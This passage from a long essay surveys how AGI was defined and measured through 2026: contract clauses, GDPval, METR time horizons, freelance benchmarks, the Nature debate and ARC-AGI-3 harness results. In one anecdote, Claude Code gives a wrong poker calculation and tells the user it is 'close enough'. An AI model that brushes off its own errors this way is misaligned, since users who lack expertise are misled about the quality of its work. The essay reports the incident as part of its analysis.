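- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI would no longer have had to offer its models to software developers only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
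- OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to end in 2030 anyway.

Microsoft would have kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But the announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply, so the experts might have had to agree privately on what counts as AGI, which researchers had failed to do.

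Both chief executives played down the term around this time. The Decoder noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that relied on the term. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would define that goal rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

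In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but two months later they removed its consequences. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

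The panel never had to rule on a declaration, so the contracts provide no evidence about whether any system is AGI. Although the two companies had skilled lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI precisely, they first relied on a sum of money, then on the panel's judgment, and finally did without a definition.

### GDPval

Researchers have meanwhile tried to measure the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each task is a request, often with files attached, for a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering design. The average task takes a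 professional seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without labels, and said which was better. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

Claude's score of 47.6% includes ties, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If graders called one pair in ten a tie, for example, that model would win 45%, tie 10% and score 55%. Claude was therefore a little further behind the experts than its score suggests. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok, made by xAI, occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so whether a model can "outperform" experts at this kind of work is partly a matter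 of taste.

Some of the failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 put black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work, including by looking at its documents as images, the squares disappeared. Better instructions raised its results by five percentage points. The 47.6% figure also dates from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

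GDPval directly tests whether a machine outperforms people at economically valuable tasks. It is a weak test of autonomy, because the request contains everything the model needs to know and the model gets one attempt, without conversation. People at work often have to find out what the task is, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. GDPval is also a limited test of whether machines outperform people at "most" economically valuable work, because it covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital, and leaves out tasks that involve physical labour, talking to colleagues or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

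### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concentrates on autonomy. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. They calculated it in three steps:

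1. They had skilled people attempt most of the 170 tasks, which were mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They estimated the times for some of the others.
2. They ran each model on every task about eight times and used software to mark the results.
3. They fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve is:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

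Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 0.5. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β.

For OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of about 110 minutes. They also found that a model's 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then β is about 0.86 and the curve gives these predictions:

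| Time the task takes a person | Example | Chance that o3 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 90% |
| 22 minutes | | 80% |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between two formats | 64% |
| 110 minutes | | 50% |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share trades run much faster | 22% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The model may need only a few minutes. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work alone. A 50% success rate is also better than it sounds, because people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks (286 of 558).

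Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

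The individual horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon could have been from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly every task in the test. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more allowance for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

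Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make some real repairs to METR's own software. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, o3's 110 minutes would correspond to between 6 and 22 minutes of work by someone who knew the software well. Most employees know their jobs well, so a horizon based on contractors overstates a model's ability to replace them.

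METR's tasks leave out even more of the economy than GDPval's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* notes that software can score all the 2025 tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. METR has since added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

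AI companies' internal figures suggest a large gap between these tasks and ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with 80% horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relied on scores from other benchmarks. But real work is also messier than a test, and Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

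### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the best claim to measure economically valuable work because it tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its result at least as good as the professional's. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who had helped write the definition of AGI that does not include wages, also helped build the index.

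The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

The 2025 result is hard to reconcile with GDPval's. The two studies appeared within a few weeks of each other, and both compared finished work with a professional's. But the best model in GDPval matched professionals on nearly half of the tasks, while the best agent in the other study matched them on one project in forty. The most likely explanation is that GDPval's tasks are self-contained pieces of a job with complete instructions, while a freelance client pays for a whole project and can reject it over a single serious fault. In an invented example, if a project had five parts and an agent did each acceptably half the time, independently, it would complete only about 3% of projects. If it did each part acceptably 84% of the time, it would complete about 42%. Steady progress on parts of a job could therefore look like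 a sudden leap on the whole.

The index therefore tests autonomy and economic value together, over a complete project. It counts a tie as a success, which is a loose reading of "outperform". Its main gap is that it does not cover "most" work, because freelance projects that people can do remotely are a small and unusual part of all work. They usually have a clear end, unlike an office manager's job. Even a score of 90% would not show how well an agent could do a job that requires learning who to ask, remembering what went wrong last year and keeping a difficult customer.

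### Why scores and jobs can disagree

If machines did most paid work better and more cheaply than people, employers should eventually use them to do it. Critics sometimes argue that if AI were that capable, the employment figures would show it. Todd thinks true AGI could also speed up economic growth, which stayed at a steady 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. But Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and economic growth lagging indicators. They point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or even decades to spread, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules.

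Suppose that one year after a system meets the charter's definition, there is still an 80% chance that its effect on employment is small. If no such system exists, the chance of a small effect is 95%. Observing a small effect multiplies the odds that the system exists by the likelihood ratio, 80/95 or about 0.84, which barely changes them. After ten years, the chance of a small effect might be only 10% if the system exists, so observing one would divide the odds by nearly ten. The percentages are invented, but any reasonable ones would make a small effect much stronger evidence against the system's existence after ten years than after one.

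If a machine were better and cheaper than people at almost every job, as in Todd's reading of the charter, employers who ignored it would lose money, and new companies could use it from the start without having to replace any staff. Small or slow effects on jobs and profits would therefore be real evidence against a claim that such a machine exists, but very weak evidence against the claim that a model can do half of a set of well-defined office tasks.

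Large effects would not prove much about capability either. A company can replace a receptionist with a telephone menu that isn't good at the job, if it is willing to accept worse service for its callers.

High test scores are just as poor a guide to economic effects, partly because someone has to check the model's work. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, and a model's first attempt is good enough 47.6% of the time, as Claude's was on GDPval. If the expert spends an hour checking each attempt and redoes the whole task when it isn't good enough, the average time is 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours, or about 4.7, which is a third less than without the model. If the model succeeded only 10% of the time, the average would be 7.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without it.

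So a model that comes close to matching professionals may save a third of their time without replacing any of them. At a 90% success rate, the average time per task falls to 1.7 hours, but the employer still needs somebody who could have done the task and can recognise a bad result. A company that saves three-quarters of the time on each report may also need just as many analysts if customers order enough extra reports at the lower price, and no benchmark measures how many more they will order.

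## The argument that AGI already exists, and the replies, early 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February by four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that current large language models already have general intelligence at a human level. Companies want AI that is fast, efficient and profitable, and measures of paid work reward these qualities, but the four scholars regard them as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had declared AGI "already here" in 2023, but Chen, Belkin and colleagues had much stronger models to cite.

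### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They take this to mean sufficient breadth, which is ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, which is doing well in those areas. They set no exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is far better than people at arithmetic.

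According to Johnson, who described the essay for the university, they reject four common requirements:

- Perfection, because even specialists have gaps in their knowledge.
- Universality, because no single person can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness, because the brain is only one possible design for a mind.
- Superintelligence, because people have general intelligence without exceeding themselves.

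They then sort the evidence into tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Met by early 2026, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No |

They think it would be unfair to demand the superhuman tier, since almost no one reaches it. As Chen summarizes it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

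### From behaviour to intelligence

The argument has three premises:

1. People recognise general intelligence in each other from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. The same behaviour should count equally when it comes from a machine.
3. Current models behave at least as impressively as many people whose intelligence nobody doubts.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the same behaviour should count equally whether it comes from a person or a machine. Tim Maudlin, one of the philosophers discussing the essay in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares judging by behaviour to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making imitations. Maudlin says that knowing what produced the behaviour is part of the evidence, and that using this knowledge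 isn't a bias against machines.

This is a good point, and it doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. A student who wins a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember what she did last Tuesday and learn to work a till. A model can win the medal without these abilities, so its medal is weaker evidence of general intelligence than hers.

Maudlin also makes the stronger claim that no output could be enough by itself, because a gigantic lookup table like Block's could produce it. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

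In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. This is a serious problem when the test stands in for something else, as when a judge treats fluent prose as a sign of thought, but much less of one when the test is the task people want done. Engineers, for example, design aircraft to fly and then judge them by whether they fly. Salvaggio accepts something similar for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, but not for consoling a lonely person.

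In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks that weighing the evidence is a mistake. We know stage magicians aren't doing real magic, however good the trick looks, because they use sleight of hand. He thinks AI's methods rule out real intelligence in the same way, because computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. This is close to Searle's position, and accepting it would not change what any machine can do. Feser's more useful objection is that the definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence.

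The two versions of the definition also set different standards. A list of successes can't show that a model meets the stricter one, "almost all cognitive tasks", because the list leaves out the failures. "Sufficient breadth and depth" is easier to meet, but readers have to decide for themselves what is sufficient. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the essay's question yes in one sense and no in another.

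### Learning after training

Critics also named specific things the models lacked. Such a gap may count against a system's generality, performance or autonomy, and some people may have it too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also asks whether developers could close each gap with current methods or would need a different kind of system.

Todd objected that models could not learn from experience going back further than their context, the material they can take in at once, which he put at about a week's worth. Chen and colleagues answer a related objection, that models need far more data than children do to learn a concept. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner will probably pick up the next game sooner too. Both masters can also keep learning, so the comparison doesn't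 address systems that stop learning.

David Duffy, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, compares the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave people unable to form lasting memories, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. So a lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, is a poor reason to deny that a system has any general intelligence, but a better reason to deny that it can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, since these include learning a job.

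Early in 2026, many users worked around the problem with written notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models write and run software, can read a file of standing instructions. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* recommends adding a reminder to the file whenever Claude makes a mistake, and says this is the beginning of models "feeling like they’re continually learning". But the file, like other written notes, is a poor substitute for practice.

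### Long tasks, false statements and goals

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that language models struggle with long tasks, lack persistent goals, and depend on people to set up and correct their work. These objections mainly concern level and autonomy. A model that can start almost any task but loses track of it after two days is still broad. METR's tests showed that people often fail at long tasks too.

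Performance on long tasks improved quickly in 2026. By March, Cotra thought her January software forecasts were much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described progress on very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. Results on METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index had also risen sharply by November.

Progress in reducing false statements was less steady. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. But people seem to be better at noticing when they might be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The people and the models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

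Later in 2026, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Claude Opus 5 led two tests of office work but had a 50% hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge, 14 points higher than the rate for the earlier Opus 4.8. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know, not the share of all its answers that are false.

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner replies in the Daily Nous discussion that a general intelligence may need to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle example doesn't show otherwise. Most people can form such goals, so the condition isn't unfair to machines. But anyone who scores autonomy separately, as Morris and colleagues do,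 can accept Conner's point and still call the models general.

### Unfamiliar problems

If models can solve only problems like those in their training, they lack generality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare them to pigeons in a 1964 experiment that learned to pick out photographs of people, including ones they had never seen. This success didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate even without key information, but became unstable after small changes. A model that can answer without the information it should need has probably found a shortcut in the test.

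By early 2026, models had also solved some of the open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the models mostly searched for and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems were open because they were obscure. The point about obscurity applies only to the results they discuss, since it could not explain how a model solved a famous problem. Their point about recombination is weaker, because much of human mathematics also combines known techniques.

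Results on unfamiliar puzzles were mixed. Models nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2 during 2026, but did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in which players have to explore, work out how each game behaves, and decide what to aim for. *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, reports scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores are strong evidence of a weakness in those two models, but not that the weakness will last, because models had also started near zero on ARC-AGI-2.

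### Bodies

Chen and colleagues regard requiring a body for intelligence as a human-centred bias. They say people would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that their definition refers to what humans can do, and that some of those tasks involve moving and handling things. To exclude such tasks, Chen and colleagues would have to argue that the tasks aren't cognitive, not just that the objection is biased.

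Conner gives a different reason for requiring a body: a general intelligence must adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking had a body and received such feedback. Software agents can get some feedback without a body, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. They therefore partly meet the requirement for feedback, but not a requirement for physical skill.

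*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, accepts that models had no bodies and that continual learning was not fully solved, but calls the models "minimum viable AGI". It confidently predicts that, with a few weeks and some advances in robotics, people could use those models to make sandwiches, though the advances in robotics might be the hard part.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call human intelligence "social, embodied and collective" and object to comparing AI with isolated individuals. Their objection may justify comparing AI with teams or whole societies as well, but it is a poor reason to deny that a model is intelligent, since no individual has all the abilities of a society either.

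### The uneven profile

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast with the familiar human pattern. Among Todd's examples from early 2026, AI models failed at simple web navigation, could not pilot a drone, and managed a vending machine badly when someone was trying to cheat them. He thought the same models were superhuman at reading and recalling information.

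Chen and colleagues can point out that individual people are uneven too, but very few combine expert mathematics with an inability to find their way around a website. Uneven abilities make it misleading to give a model a single level, but they don't show that the model is narrow. There may also be no single moment when AI reaches "human level", because it will pass people at different tasks in different years. The improvements of 2026 raised many of the low scores, but the contrast between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models' abilities remained uneven.

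### Ball and Cotra on Claude Opus 4.5

A few weeks before the Nature essay, the AI policy writer Dean Ball made a similar claim about one system. *Claude Codes* quotes him as saying that "opus 4.5 in claude code is basically AGI". He argued that anyone could now have custom software made "with quite high reliability". According to Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, Ball also said that Claude Opus 4.5 at least met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

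Some evidence supported Ball's view. A Google engineer gave Claude Code a description of a problem, and in an hour it produced roughly what her team had built over the previous year. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, although AI's economic effects were still muted.

*Claude Codes* also describes a less impressive session, in which the AI researcher Noam Brown was building a poker program. He asked Claude Code how much a player with $100 in the pot would lose on average by always folding. The correct answer was $100, but Claude Code said $93 and told him that was close enough. Brown could find the underlying error because he was an expert on such programs, but someone who needed the program because they lacked that expertise might have accepted the answer.

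Cotra argued that Opus 4.5 didn't meet OpenAI's definition, because it couldn't do some useful cognitive tasks, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents did worse on open-ended projects partly because they lacked flexible long-term memory and couldn't learn on the job, and that better software around the model would not be enough to fix this. But she considered the word "AGI" vague and didn't much want to argue over it, and she agreed that people had built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent".

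Cotra proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could copy itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz and make chips from it, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. She thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would happen within ten.

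The proposal is much harder to weaken than "AGI", and it reveals disagreements between people who both say that AGI has arrived but may have completely different views about whether machines could soon run a chip industry alone. It also relates closely to Cotra's main concern, whether AI could take over the world. But it would be little use to someone worried about office jobs, which might disappear long before machines could mine quartz without help.

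Self-sufficiency also depends on what people choose to build. AI might be able to run power stations while people still ran them, so the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own production soon after they can. She admits that for a time nobody may be sure how necessary the remaining workers are. Nobody could test this directly, since that would mean removing all the people.

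### Which definitions the models met

Todd compared the models of early 2026 with the best-known definitions and found that they met only the lowest level proposed by Google DeepMind.

| Definition | What it requires | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, "Emerging AGI" | At least the level of an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Met |
| Google DeepMind, "Competent AGI" | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults across such tasks | Not met |
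| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human-level scores on ten mental abilities | Not met |
| Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist | At least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not met |

Todd considers the reply that the models already had the raw intelligence for AGI and lacked only the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps were in the models' own skills. Even if they weren't, he says, building that software is a large part of the work, and AGI doesn't exist until someone does it. Redwood Research's report gives the reply some support, because it found that better software could improve results on very large tasks more than its author had expected. But a possible improvement doesn't show what an existing system can do.

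### Replacing the term

Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the concept "meaningless". He accepts g as a statistical measure but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, because they consider it too far removed from most discussion of AI.

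Others object to the effects of the term. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told *Scientific American* that it arbitrarily divided researchers into those pursuing AGI and those whose goals people dismissed as lesser, though some of those narrower goals later helped the whole field. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment. Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that each company's definition directs attention to particular abilities and helps justify its business.

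Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom gus1365199 quotes, thinks the term was more useful when AGI was far away. In about 2006 it referred to something very different from spam filters and fraud detectors. The best current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so it is no longer clear what the term refers to. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here, they may conclude from how little has changed that it was never important.

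Several people have proposed replacements for the term "AGI". Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann both use "transformative AI", but define it differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes about a "drop-in remote worker". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI" and speaks of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". The AI Futures group uses a series of stages, beginning with an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff.

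| Replacement | What it keeps or adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky): causes change on the scale of the industrial revolution | The effect on society | Any requirement of breadth, and any guide to which abilities would cause the change |
| Transformative AI (Mann): employers would hire it, without knowing it was AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay | A test with a threshold | Abilities that nobody pays for |
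| Human-level AI (Toner) | An obvious comparison with people | A good fit for systems with very uneven abilities |
| Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner) | Breadth across office work, and considerable autonomy | Physical work |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Very high ability, in large numbers | An exact threshold, and any clear requirement for ordinary practical skills |
| AI Futures' stages | Precise steps towards AI that improves itself | Breadth in the early stages, and a memorable name |

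Karnofsky's definition would cover an AI that was brilliant at science but useless at most other jobs, which matters to people mainly concerned with the consequences. Mann's definition would probably exclude the same system. The replacement term therefore already has some of the ambiguity that people dislike in "AGI".

Todd prefers to name the specific ability when possible. His list includes automating coding, AI research, most remote work, science in general, and the production of AI's own chips and power. In early 2026 he thought AI could not yet do any of these, but gave it about a 25% chance of being able to automate AI research before 2029.

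## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's claim of an AGI era, September 2026

In early September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and presented it as the start of an AGI era. The company highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games on which the best models had scored under 1% in the spring. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. Both figures are correct, and most of the difference comes from the harness, the software around the model.

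### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, with a public conversation between François Chollet and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

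The games test four skills, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as the parts of "agentic intelligence":

- Exploration: finding things out by acting, since the game volunteers very little.
- Modelling: turning what happened into a general idea of how the game works.
- Goal-setting: working out what would count as winning.
- Planning and execution: choosing a series of moves and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

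As in the earlier ARC puzzles, the designers assumed only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas.

The designers also tried to make each game unlike the others. As a rough check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Software then played the levels at random, sometimes for a million moves, to make sure luck was not enough to get past the opening level.

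Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize suspected that developers had trained models, on purpose or not, on enormous numbers of puzzles resembling its first two tests, so it wanted practice on the public games to help little.

### Scoring by the number of moves

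A player's score depends on how many moves it needs, because each move gives it a little more experience of the game. Only moves that act on the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

For each level, the score is:

Level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the player took and *h* is the human baseline. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline so that one shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last five-fifteenths.

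| Play in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes every level in the baseline number of moves | 100% |
| Finishes every level in twice as many | 25% |
| Finishes every level in five times as many | 4% |
| Matches the baseline on three levels, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Matches the baseline on the first level, then gets stuck | 6.7% |

Under these severe rules, a model that solves every game but wastes half its moves scores 25%, which a newspaper reader might take to mean that it solved a quarter of the games. A model that matched people on the first level of one game in seven, and did nothing else, would average just under 1%. The models' performance at launch was therefore about as poor as it looked from their scores.

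The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. Ten people tried each game. ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that some players solved each game, but not necessarily all of them. In the paper's example of a baseline, only four or five of the ten players finished a level.

At first the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would instead be a more typical player's number, because the old rule rewarded luck. Someone who happens to press the right key first may finish in very few moves without understanding more than other players.

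The change made the test easier. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves and a model takes 40, the model scores 36% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. ARC Prize made this change five months before Astra, when models were still scoring close to zero, so it can't have been a response to a model's success.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

None of the leading models reached 1% at the launch. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%.

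OpenAI found this puzzling. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and had finished a Pokémon game. So the company examined the harness.

It found two problems, which the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) describes in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). First, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, where Sol had learned the rules.

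OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings changed. One kept Sol's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same setup for every company, without special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

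In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much further by building a harness that had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The procedure was generous, since they reran any game that scored under 80 at a stronger setting and counted the better result. But these models scored close to zero without such help, so much of the ability must already have been in the models.

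ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
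|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold increase in about two months. For the other harness, the nearest comparison to Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that OpenAI got from Sol with the reasoning kept, though Sol played the easier public games. Either way, most of the improvement since July came from the new model.

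### A model or a system

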